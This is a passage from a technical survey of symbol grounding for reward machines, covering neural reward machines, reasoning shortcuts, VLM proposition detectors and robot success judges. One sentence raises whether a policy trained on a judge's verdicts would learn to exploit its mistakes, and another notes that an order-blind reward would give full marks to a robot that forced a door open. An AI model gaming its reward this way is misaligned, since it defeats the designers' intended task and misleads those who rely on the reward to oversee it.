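An agent can also learn to detect propositions without labelled examples if it knows the task automaton and receives correct rewards. Suppose the agent knows that it must go to the key and then to the door, but not what either looks like. If an episode ends with a reward, the last camera image must show the door, and some earlier image must show the key. A classifier can learn from many such episodes. Researchers call this semi-supervised symbol grounding, because the learner knows the logical rule and its outcome on each piece of data but has no labels for the symbols in the rule.

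*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Its setting is nearly the reverse of the one in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, since the environment supplies rewards that follow L* and the agent must infer L̂ from them.

### How a reward trains the grounder

A neural reward machine combines a known automaton with a grounder, a neural network that serves as L̂. The grounder takes the current environment state or camera image and outputs a probability for each symbol. Exactly one symbol is true at each step, so the probabilities add up to 1, and one symbol usually means "nothing of interest here". At each step, the agent receives the reward assigned to the automaton's current state.

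If the symbol is uncertain, so is the task state. The method therefore keeps a belief, a vector qₜ with one probability per task state, and updates it at every step:

qₜ = Σₚ Pₜ(p) · qₜ₋₁Mₚ,  ρₜ = qₜMᵣ

Here Pₜ(p) is the probability the grounder assigns to symbol p. The matrix Mₚ has a 1 in row u and column u′ if p takes the automaton from u to u′, and a 0 otherwise. Mᵣ links each task state to its reward in the same way, so ρₜ gives the predicted probability of each possible reward.

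The running example has four symbols, *key*, *door*, *lava* and *empty*, each meaning that the agent is in a cell of that kind. Before the step, the belief is 0.4 for *start* and 0.6 for *has key*. For the new image, the grounder outputs 0.7 for *door* and 0.1 for each of the others.

| Task state | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.40 | 0.40 × (0.7 + 0.1) | 0.32 |
| has key | 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60 × (0.1 + 0.1) | 0.16 |
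| done | 0 | 0.60 × 0.7 | 0.42 |
| failed | 0 | (0.40 + 0.60) × 0.1 | 0.10 |

Suppose the reward is 1 in *done*, −1 in *failed* and 0 elsewhere. The predicted probabilities are then 42 per cent for a reward of 1, 48 per cent for 0 and 10 per cent for −1. If the actual reward is 1, the training loss is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, −ln 0.42 ≈ 0.87.

Raising the probability of *door* from 0.7 to 0.9 would have increased the chance of *done* to 0.54 and reduced the loss to 0.62. If more confidence about the key at an earlier step had instead raised the belief in *has key* to 0.8, with *door* still at 0.7, the chance of *done* would have been 0.56 and the loss 0.58. Gradient descent can make both corrections because the update uses only multiplication and addition, so a reward at the last step also trains the grounder on earlier images. The calculation treats successive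 labels as independent, which is wrong if the agent misreads the same object twice for the same reason.

Training alternates between the policy and the grounder. The automaton's matrices stay fixed, and the grounder starts with random weights. The policy takes the environment state and the belief as input, and a standard algorithm updates the policy every five steps. After every 120 episodes, the grounder trains on the recorded states and rewards. The belief is nearly useless at first, but it improves as the grounder does. A better belief helps the policy improve, and a better policy produces more informative episodes. If the grounder becomes perfect, the system is an ordinary reward machine.

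### Why one final reward teaches little

In one task that Umili and colleagues use, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a patch of harmless lava and a door in any order. The automaton has eight states, one for each set of places visited so far, and only the state with all three is final. If the agent earns a reward only in that state, most early episodes end without any reward, and the grounder can learn almost nothing from them.

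Even when an episode succeeds, the reward doesn't determine when the agent first reached each place. The last image must show one of the three places, but it could be any of them, and the agent could have first visited the other two at any earlier steps. In a 30-step episode, there are 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 possible pairs of steps for those two visits, and six ways to match the three places to the three steps.

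The method therefore uses a shaped reward, which rises as the automaton gets closer to its final state. In this task the reward has four levels, for three, two, one and no visits left. Each first visit changes the reward immediately, so the grounder can learn which images matter. It still can't learn which of those images shows the pickaxe, because the reward depends only on how many visits remain.

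The shaped reward is also harder to provide in practice, because computing it requires knowing at every step which places the agent has visited. Something must therefore already be evaluating L*. A simulator can do that, but a person supervising a robot would probably find it much easier to judge only whether the finished task was right.

### The map and image experiments

The experiments used a small grid with five symbols, which stand for a pickaxe, a gem, a door, lava and an empty cell. The state is the agent's two coordinates in the map version and a 64×64-pixel picture of the grid in the image version. Four of the eight tasks require the agent to visit places, in a fixed order or in any order, and the other four add places to avoid.

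Umili and colleagues compared their method with two others, training each five times per task. One was a recurrent network, which has an internal memory but received only the rewards, without an automaton. The other was an ordinary reward machine with access to L*, which shows the best result a learned grounder could achieve. The neural reward machine earned almost the same rewards as the machine with L*, especially in the map version. The recurrent network did much worse and often got stuck early on a poor strategy, particularly when there were places to avoid.

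The gap shows that an automaton is useful even before the agent has learned what the symbols mean. But the experiment was an easy test of perception, because the items stayed in the same cells in every episode. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grounder then only has to recognise one image per symbol. The results are also rewards, not measurements of the grounder's accuracy, and an agent can earn high rewards even when its grounder assigns the wrong symbols.

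### Meanings that the reward cannot settle

Suppose the task is to visit the key and the door in any order. A grounder that labels the key as *door* and the door as *key* will still predict every reward correctly, so training on rewards won't correct the swap. This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines as a solution that fits the training data as well as possible but gives the symbols the wrong meanings.

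Complete data does not prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, with every possible pair of digits in the training set. Of the networks that learned the sums almost perfectly, 83 to 100 per cent had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the network had to classify each digit separately.

For reward machines, Umili and colleagues study shortcuts that rename the symbols. A renaming replaces each symbol in a trace with one from the same alphabet, and it may replace two different symbols with the same one. An alphabet of n symbols has nⁿ renamings, including the identity, which changes nothing. A renaming preserves a formula if it never changes whether a trace satisfies the formula. A symbol is ungroundable through a formula if some renaming preserves the formula but changes that symbol. An agent could then observe every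 possible trace and still not know what the symbol means.

With the alphabet {a, b, c} and one symbol per step, there are 27 renamings. The formula F a ∧ F b requires a and b in any order. The trace (a, b) satisfies it, so the renamed trace must too, and α must therefore either keep a and b or swap them. It must also keep c, because if it turned c into a or b, some trace made of c and one other symbol would wrongly count as a success. Only the identity and the swap remain, so a and b are ungroundable and c is not.

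The formula F(a ∧ F b) requires a and then b. The only two-step trace that satisfies it is (a, b), so α must map a and b to themselves. It must also map c to itself, because otherwise (a, c) or (c, b) would count as a success. α must therefore be the identity, so the agent can in principle learn all three meanings.

### Searching for the surviving renamings

The grid tasks have five symbols and therefore 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings. Testing each one for logical equivalence took about 400 seconds per task. Umili and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm, which tries to refute each renaming with short traces:

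1. Make every renaming a candidate, and give each candidate all the traces of one symbol.
2. Run the automaton on each trace and on its renamed version. If the rewards differ, discard the candidate.
3. Extend the remaining traces by one symbol in every possible way. Skip a trace if it and its renamed version have both reached states that the automaton can't leave. Skip an extension if it changes the automaton's state in neither version.
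4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to extend. The remaining candidates preserve the formula.

For the task "a, then b", the renaming that swaps a and b fails in the first round if the reward is shaped, because a raises the reward and b does not. A longer trace can only eliminate more candidate renamings, so the algorithm never has to reconsider one that it has discarded. The algorithm took an average of 0.6 seconds for the visiting tasks and 0.2 seconds for the tasks with places to avoid. An average of 27.3 renamings, including the identity, survived for the visiting tasks and 6 for the tasks with places to avoid.

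The individual counts are more informative than the averages, because each is a product of separate ambiguities.

| Task, with symbols a to e | Survivors | Source of the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| a and b in any order | 54 | 2 orders of a and b × 27 for c, d, e |
| a, b and c in any order | 24 | 6 orders of a, b, c × 4 for d, e |
| a, then b | 27 | 27 for c, d, e |
| a, then b; also c at any time | 4 | 4 for d, e |
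| a and b in any order; never c | 8 | 2 orders of a and b × 4 for d, e |
| a and b in any order; never c or d | 8 | 2 orders of a and b × 4 for c, d |
| a, then b; never c | 4 | 4 for d, e |
| a, then b; never c or d | 4 | 4 for c, d |

Much of the ambiguity concerns symbols that the formula never mentions, because these are interchangeable. The formula "a, then b" has 27 survivors, and all of them get a and b right. The formula "a and b in any order; never c" has only 8, but half of them confuse a with b. A designer should therefore check which symbols the survivors change as well as how many survivors there are.

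The algorithm suits automata that only move forward, like these. On a patrol that keeps returning to its first state, the traces would keep growing unless the search also recorded which pairs of states it had already compared. The restriction to one symbol per step also matters, because if several propositions can be true at once, each combination needs its own symbol. The three propositions of the running example would then need eight symbols, which have almost 17 million renamings.

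### Reusing the grounder on another task

A renaming of the symbols that preserves the formula does no harm on the task where the agent learned it. For example, if the grounder swaps the key and the door, the automaton enters the state "door visited" when the agent has visited the key, but the policy still learns from rewards what to do in that state.

The harm comes when a designer reuses the same grounder to supply rewards for the next task, "the key, then the door". The agent is then rewarded for going to the door first and the key second, and according to the grounder's labels it succeeds every time. Symbols that the training task doesn't mention carry a similar risk. After training only on "the key, then the door", the grounder may label lava as *empty*, which does no harm until a new specification adds "never touch lava".

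Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. If engineers then put it in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, it could drive into people. They also tested one method on real dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Trained only on the correct driving actions, the method reached an F1 score of 71 out of 100 for the actions but 39 for the concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68.

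### A few labels, or more tasks

Labels are the most direct remedy. In the key-and-door example, one labelled image of the key would rule out the swap if the grounder treats other images of the key the same way. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, describes a method that relies on this by giving each symbol a few labelled examples and classifying new inputs by their similarity to them. If the inputs for each symbol form a separate cluster, one example per symbol can remove as many shortcuts as labelling everything. The method worked on digits and simple shapes, but not on the dashcam images.

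Labels may also be too weak relative to the other training signals. In a 2023 experiment on digit sums that used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, the F1 score for digits was 22 or below for all three methods even with digit labels added. Two of the methods reached 88 and 99 when the training also encouraged the network to use all ten digits equally often.

Training on several tasks can remove shortcuts without any symbol labels. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the only renamings left are those that work for every task. In the alphabet {a, b, c}, "a and b in any order" allows a swap of a and b, while "a and c in any order" allows a swap of a and c. Neither swap works for both tasks, so the two tasks together determine all three meanings. But adding "never c" to "a and b in any order" does not help, because swapping a and b preserves both formulas.

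Digit experiments showed the same effect. On a small set of digit pairs, networks trained only on the sums scored 0 for recognising the digits. Networks trained only on the products scored between 38 and 78, depending on the method, and those trained on both scored at least 98.

Pannacci and colleagues applied this remedy to reinforcement learning. They trained one grounder and a policy together on 10,000 formulas, each with its own automaton. The policy takes the unfinished part of the formula as input. The reward is 1 when the agent satisfies the formula, −1 when it can no longer do so and 0 otherwise, so training needs no shaped reward. The items move to new random places in every episode, so the grounder can't memorise the layout.

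The table shows average returns in two environments. One is a grid of items, and the other is FlatWorld, a plane with coloured circles. The "earlier method", published by Kuo and colleagues in 2020, builds a network from one module for each symbol and each operator, and never outputs explicit labels.

| Test | Learned grounder | True L* | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
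| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Grid, with something to avoid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Grid, avoidance and longer sequences | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| FlatWorld, several sequences at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| FlatWorld, more sequences than in training | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| FlatWorld, with something to avoid | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

On the grid, the grounder settled within a million frames, 5 per cent of the training run. It learned faster when the task included something to avoid, because each violation brought an immediate penalty. In FlatWorld, its accuracy rose above 95 per cent but did not reach 100, because it is hard to tell exactly when the agent has entered a circle. The avoidance tasks in FlatWorld failed even with the true L*, so wrong labels were not the main obstacle there. All the symbols in these experiments describe where the agent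 is. A symbol meaning "the agent holds the key" would be a harder test, because the evidence may be a few pixels between the gripper's fingers.

When neither labels nor extra tasks are available, engineers can still look for signs of a shortcut. The 2025 survey suggests training several grounders from different random starts and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ but predict the rewards equally well, the rewards do not determine what the symbols mean. Matching outputs do not rule out a shortcut, because all the grounders may have learned the same one. Renaming the symbols after training can fix a grounder that has swapped two of them, but not one that gives lava and pits the same label.

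### When the automaton is unknown too

*Neural Reward Machines* assumes that a designer has supplied the automaton. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops this assumption and learns the matrices Mₚ and Mᵣ from the rewards, along with the grounder. The designer chooses only the number of symbols and the number of task states. Other methods also learn an automaton, but from noisy labels that already have a meaning.

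An automaton's matrices contain only zeros and ones, but learned matrices could contain any probabilities. To push these probabilities towards zero or one, the method divides the network's raw scores by a small temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. With τ = 1, scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. With τ = 0.1, they become 0.99995 and 0.00005.

In the same map and image environments, this method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with something to avoid. Using 5 or 30 task states gave similar rewards. The number of symbols was always set to the true number, five, but Dewidar and Umili acknowledge that this number would often be unknown in practice.

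Dewidar and Umili also argue that an automaton is easier to explain than a recurrent network. That seems right about the automaton's structure, but its symbols are identified only by number. If symbols 2 and 4 are swapped in both the grounder and the automaton, every prediction stays the same. Someone has to look at the images that activate symbol 2 before the automaton can be compared with what a designer wanted.

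Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without rewards and instead observe an expert who knows the task. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different task states. For example, a patrolling robot may turn left in a corridor if it has visited room A, and turn right if it has visited room B.

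Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint on two unknown tables, one giving the label of every cell and the other giving the automaton's transitions. A constraint solver then finds all the tables that satisfy every constraint. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S|u² steps add no information, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of task states allowed. For a patrol of four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid with u = 4, the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but nine steps were enough in practice. The solver found 36 solutions that differed only in the names of the labels and task states, so an engineer would only have to attach the right names.

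Those nine steps already produced 414 million constraints and took up almost 25 gigabytes. A more selective version queries the pairs of histories on which the remaining solutions are most evenly split, so each answer can eliminate about half of those solutions. It needed about 300,000 constraints and half the computing time. The method still requires a finite list of states and the expert's exact action probabilities after each history. Its labelling function is a 16-cell table, so it can't label a state that isn't in the table.

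### Learning from logical descriptions of videos

Logical formulas can also train detectors without an agent or a reward. *LASER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) pairs each training video with a temporal-logic description of what happens in it. For a video of someone removing a box, the description might state that a hand touches the box on the desk and that later the box is not on the desk. A network outputs probabilities for facts such as "the box is on the desk" at each moment. A logic program uses them to calculate the probability that the description is true, and training raises that probability. Where no description exists, GPT-4 writes one from the video's caption.

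Suppose a two-step video is described as "climbing until walking". The network gives walking a probability of 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 at the second, and climbing 0.9 at the first. If the facts are independent, the description holds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.75. Real videos have many more facts, which makes the exact calculation slow, so LASER approximates it.

On videos of people handling everyday objects, LASER reached an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for Migimatsu and Bohg's method. LASER scored 0.73 with descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from captions. The test labels contain errors because they came from the action names, as Migimatsu and Bohg's training labels did.

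The descriptions alone were not enough. When Huang and colleagues trained the network only to match each video with its own description and not with those of other videos, F1 was 0.31. Adding hints about whether each event came early or late, and how long it lasted, raised F1 to 0.58. Adding common-sense rules as well, such as that a rigid object is not fluid, raised it to 0.77.

In another test, the network started from SigLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. Training with LASER raised its accuracy from 69 to 70 per cent on relations between two objects, and from 20 to 32 per cent on properties of single objects.

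## Vision-language models as detectors of single propositions

The detectors in the last two sections had to learn each proposition from labels, rewards or descriptions. A vision-language model (VLM) is pretrained on data that already includes objects such as keys, doors and hands, so an engineer can make a detector for a new proposition by writing a question about it.

### From a question to a probability

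Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, built detectors of this kind to check computer-generated videos. Their system, NeuS-V, measures whether a video made from a text prompt shows the right events in the right order. It handles each proposition in four steps:

1. Insert the proposition into a fixed question, "Is there … present in the sequence of frames?", and instruct the model to answer only Yes or No.
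2. Send the question to the model together with three consecutive frames.
3. Read off the probability that the model gave to its answer.
4. Adjust this confidence using a threshold chosen on labelled examples.

Step 3 is possible because a language model gives a raw score to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If Yes scores 2.0, No scores 0.5 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of Yes is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82.

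If a model is calibrated, 82 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.82 are right. Without calibration, the confidence can't be read as the probability that an answer is right. To choose the threshold, Sharan and colleagues ran the model on 40,000 pairs of images and captions. In some pairs the caption matched the image, and in the others it came from a different image picked at random. They tried every confidence score as the threshold and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy.

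Random captions are easy to reject, because they usually describe a completely different scene. A picture of a closed gripper beside a key is much harder to tell from one of a gripper holding the key. A threshold set using random captions may therefore be too low for *key* and let through many false positives. An engineer would probably set a better threshold using near misses from the robot's own camera. Maximising accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is wrong for *lava* if missing a contact is worse than a false alarm.

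### From frames to a verdict on the whole video

Suppose the prompt describes someone picking up a key and then opening a door, and the video has three frames. The propositions here are *key* ("a hand picks up the key") and *door* ("the door opens"). The table gives the adjusted confidences and the resulting probability of each label set.

| Frame | *key* | *door* | { } | {key} | {door} | {key, door} |
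|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

NeuS-V treats each label set in each frame as a state of a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. The probability of moving into a state is the product for its label set, which is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 for {key} in frame 2. The chain has 4³ = 64 paths, and a program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy F(key ∧ F door). The total is 0.76, of which the most likely path (nothing, then *key*, then *door*) contributes 0.47. Reversing the order of the three frames lowers the total to 0.24.

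Like the belief update in *Neural Reward Machines*, this calculation treats the errors in different frames as independent, so small confidences can add up over a long video. If no door opens in 100 frames but the detector gives *door* a confidence of 0.02 in each, the chain gives "eventually *door*" a probability of 87 per cent. The adjustment in step 4 therefore has to push such low values very close to zero.

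Twenty people rated how well videos from four generators matched 160 prompts. The table shows how closely NeuS-V's scores followed their ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Detector | Gen-3 | Pika | T2V-Turbo-v2 | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B), one frame | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| InternVL2 (8B), one frame | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
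| InternVL2 (8B), three frames | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The choice of model and the number of frames both made a large difference, even with the same formulas. Llama was overconfident, and calibration did not fix this. If right and wrong answers have similar confidence scores, no threshold can separate them.

The method is slow because it needs one model call for every proposition in every group of frames. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes up to 130 times as long as sending a question about the video straight to a VLM. The paper's faster version encodes each group of frames once and evaluates all the propositions against the stored encoding. Before that, CLIP, a small and fast image-text model, discards frames that resemble none of the propositions, and nearly identical frames share their labels. Together, these changes made the system up to 13 times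 faster without reducing its accuracy.

The fast filter introduces its own errors because every discarded frame counts as false for every proposition, and the VLM never checks those frames. *RT-NeuS* therefore sets the filter to keep doubtful frames. A proposition that stays true for many frames will probably still be detected, but a brief contact with lava might be missed. CLIP also tends to miss small changes in pose or contact, so the system runs the VLM on the two frames either side of each selected frame.

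### Which propositions are hard

Video ratings measure the quality of the labels only indirectly. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs as detectors for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner needs the truth value of each proposition, which the VLM supplies by answering a yes-or-no question. In one set of tasks, the agent rearranges coloured blocks in columns, with every block visible. In the other, a simulated household robot sorts groceries, packs food and shuts windows.

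In the block tasks, the stronger models were almost perfect at judging whether one column is to the left or right of another and whether one block is on another. They were worse at judging whether a block is "clear" (has nothing on top of it). In the household tasks, even the strongest models were less than 90 per cent accurate on "next to", "open" and "reachable".

The image alone may not be enough to determine whether these three propositions are true. "Next to" needs a maximum distance, which the question doesn't give. "Reachable" depends on the length of the robot's arm. "Open" may depend on a gap a few pixels wide, and one model labelled an open window as closed because its panes were in line with the frame.

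With the VLM as detector, the planner solved 46 per cent of the block tasks but only 5 per cent of the household tasks. When the VLM chose the actions itself, it solved 9 per cent of the block tasks and 34 per cent of the household tasks. Merler and colleagues attribute the planner's poor household result to wrong labels, since an episode can need up to 120 labels. If each label were right 99 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, only 30 per cent of episodes with 120 labels would have no errors. The simulator also filled in most propositions that were out of view, which made this part of the test easier than real life.

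These figures are averages over five open-weight models. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, showed the same pattern, but it dates from December 2025 and later models may do better. Accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a VLM labelled 86.7 per cent of propositions correctly in an experiment with one robot arm and 98.5 per cent in another with two arms.

Spatial relations can depend on the camera too. A key that appears to the left of a box from across the table appears to its right from the robot's side. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026), a benchmark of such relations, therefore includes pictures from both a fixed camera and one on the robot. It counts a relation as correct only if the model also gets the two objects in the right order. A designer who writes "left of" in a specification has to state which viewpoint it refers to.

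For propositions that depend on distance, *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026) argues for using a VLM to identify the objects and separate perception tools, such as a depth camera, to measure where they are. This would suit the hand-written test for *key* described earlier, which needs the distance between the gripper and the key. The VLM could find both objects in the image, the depth camera could supply their positions, and one line of code could apply the 2 cm threshold. The threshold would then be visible and adjustable, unlike when the VLM answers the whole question.

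### Prompts that improve the labels

In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used VLM labels to plan for a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to tidy a table and operate a juicer. Their system, Pix2Pred, learned from at most ten human demonstrations of each task. The planner produced a correct plan in 25 of 30 tests, and wrong labels caused all five failures.

They report, without giving figures, that two things were essential for accurate labels. One was asking the model to explain its answers, especially to describe what had changed between the images before and after an action. This worked much better than labelling a single scene. The other was writing each object's name on the image, so that the model could tell "cup0" from "cup1". They added names only in simulation, because the real scenes did not need them.

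The comparison prompt also contains the robot's latest action and the model's previous labels. A mistake in those labels can carry over to the next step. During training, Athalye and colleagues sent a second prompt asking the model to check for this. Naming the action could also cause errors, because the model first has to list the expected changes. After a failed grasp, it might label the key as held because the robot has just tried to pick it up. The demonstrations contained only successful actions, so they could not reveal this problem.

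Pix2Pred also lets the model answer "unknown" when an object is missing from the image or the answer isn't clear, and the system treats "unknown" as false. This default is cautious for *key*, since the agent gets no credit for a key that isn't visible. It is risky for *lava*, because the agent would count as safe whenever the camera's view was blocked. An engineer would have to choose a default for each proposition.

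Asking for reasoning may not help in general. In *ViPlan*, Merler and colleagues found that when they asked for it, the share of block tasks solved fell from 47 to 44 per cent and the share of household tasks solved rose from 4 to 6 per cent, both changes within the margin of error. They asked about one image at a time and mostly used smaller models. The benefit in Pix2Pred may therefore have come more from comparing two images than from the reasoning.

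The wording of a proposition also affects how well a VLM detects it. Pix2Pred has the VLM propose more than 100 candidates in most settings, including synonyms such as "cooked" and "grilled". A search then keeps a few that help with planning and that the VLM labels consistently. An engineer whose specification is already fixed could test several phrasings on a few labelled images and keep the most accurate one.

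*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) puts each question to a VLM in five phrasings and takes the majority answer. If each answer were right 85 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 97 per cent of the time. The real gain must be smaller, because all five answers come from the same model and the same image. For hidden objects, the system has a better method than voting. It first asks the VLM whether the view is good enough to answer the question. If not, the VLM suggests a direction, the robot moves that way and the system tries again, up to a fixed number of views.

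### Judging the whole task at once

A VLM can also judge whether an entire task succeeded by answering a single question, such as "did the robot put the ring on the peg?" Du, Konyushkova and colleagues introduced this approach in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). They treated success detection as answering questions about images and tested it on unfamiliar instructions and environments. A VLM used this way does the same job as the hand-written success checkers described earlier.

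Training a good judge requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures from successful demonstrations in two ways. The first keeps the video but changes the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot has failed to "clean the pot". The second cuts the video short before the robot has finished. Models trained on this data score each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

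Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, with scores that people checked. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.69), GPT-5 (0.81) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.85). The worst model's average error was 1.61. No model was reliable throughout. Their model's error rose to 1.39 on one two-armed robot, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across the data sources. An average error doesn't show how often a failed attempt gets a 5.

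Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with these scores. The table shows its success rate over 20 attempts per task.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| a person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation experiments, robots trained faster with a learned progress score than with a learned success-or-failure signal. The intermediate rewards of a reward machine serve a similar purpose.

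Two more judges appeared later in 2026. *Robometer*, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, learns from the progress visible in each frame and from comparisons between attempts. Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 attempts to make *RoboJev*, which receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and the last frame from any other camera. RoboJev computes the probability that an attempt succeeded from its scores for the tokens "true" and "false", after dividing them by a temperature of 0.9 chosen on separate data. The division moves each probability slightly further from one half.

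Chen tested the judges on 268 attempts with a robot model that RoboJev had trained on and 459 attempts from laboratories or robots that were new to RoboJev. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure.

| Judge | Input | Familiar robot, balanced accuracy | New settings, balanced accuracy | New settings, AUROC |
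|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 frames | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| the same model before fine-tuning | 10 frames | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
| Robometer-4B | whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.818 |

Fine-tuning helped on the familiar robot and made no clear difference elsewhere. The general-purpose models from 2026 also did worse in new settings, though they were given fewer frames and might do better with more. Robometer's AUROC in new settings is much better than its balanced accuracy. This suggests that it ranks attempts fairly well but that the fixed cut-off of 0.5 doesn't suit it.

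RoboJev's probabilities are also less reliable in new settings, where the average gap between predicted probability and actual success rate was 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the familiar robot. The gap grew mostly because RoboJev gave successful attempts probabilities that were too low. Anyone using it on a new robot would need some labelled attempts from that robot to set the threshold, much as they would with a classifier trained from scratch.

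In 65 of 200 attempts from public datasets, the person labelling them could not tell from the video whether the robot had succeeded. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, so a judge's real error rate on such videos is unknown. Chen also did not test whether rewording the instruction changes RoboJev's verdict, a known weakness of similar models, or whether a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to exploit its mistakes.

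### One proposition at a time or the whole task

In the running example, a single verdict can miss brief events and the order of events. Ten evenly spaced frames from a one-minute attempt are almost seven seconds apart, so if the robot touches lava for one second, the chance that any frame shows it is about 15 per cent. The last frame may show a key and an open door, but not which came first. Earlier frames matter even for ordinary tasks. RoboJev's AUROC in new settings fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it had only the final frame.

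A detector for *lava* that runs at every step would be far more likely to catch the contact. It would also show which part of the task went wrong, and it could be reused in other specifications. The policy needs such labels anyway to track the task state.

Detecting single propositions requires many more decisions, each of which can be wrong, and much more computing. RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per verdict on one high-end chip and costs about 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts. That is very little for judging finished attempts, but a detector that took as long for each label would need three days to label a million training steps for a single proposition, or nine days for the three in the example.

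It isn't clear which approach gives more accurate verdicts on the same videos. Sharan and colleagues compared NeuS-V with VLMs that answered a list of yes-or-no questions without any temporal logic, and NeuS-V's scores were closer to human ratings. But they used different VLMs for the two, and their results show that the choice of VLM alone can make a large difference.

A reward can also combine the two kinds of signal. Goel, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering*, trained a model to find the relevant parts of a long video before answering a question about it. Answer correctness determines 70 per cent of the reward, and the share of the required propositions that a detector finds in the retrieved clips determines the other 30 per cent. If a question mentions four events and the detector finds three in the clips,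 the model earns three quarters of that 30 per cent even when its answer is wrong.

This reward ignores the order of the events, which is sensible for a search that may find the later event first. If used for the key-and-door task, it would give the maximum score to a robot that forced the door open and then picked up the key.

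## How one wrong label spreads through the task automaton

A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still cause frequent errors in a long task, because the automaton uses its output at every step. Suppose the detector for *key* has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and the agent spends 100 steps looking for the key. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of no false positive is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In the other 63 per cent or so of episodes, the automaton moves to *has key* before the agent has found the key.

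The machine has no transition from *has key* back to *start*. The detector may well be right at the next step, but the machine stays in *has key* because *key* has no effect there. The agent now heads for a door it can't open. Li and colleagues point out that the agent computes each estimate of the task state from the previous one, so a single error carries over into all later estimates.

To keep the chance of a false advance below 5 per cent over 100 steps, the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 2,000. The coffee sensor described earlier is 99 per cent accurate, so it makes errors 20 times as often. For a search of 1,000 steps, the rate must be about 1 in 20,000.

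False negatives for *key* do less damage because the agent keeps holding the key. Even if the detector misses it 20 per cent of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 1 in 10 million. The detector has only one chance to catch an event that lasts one step, such as the mining robot's dig.

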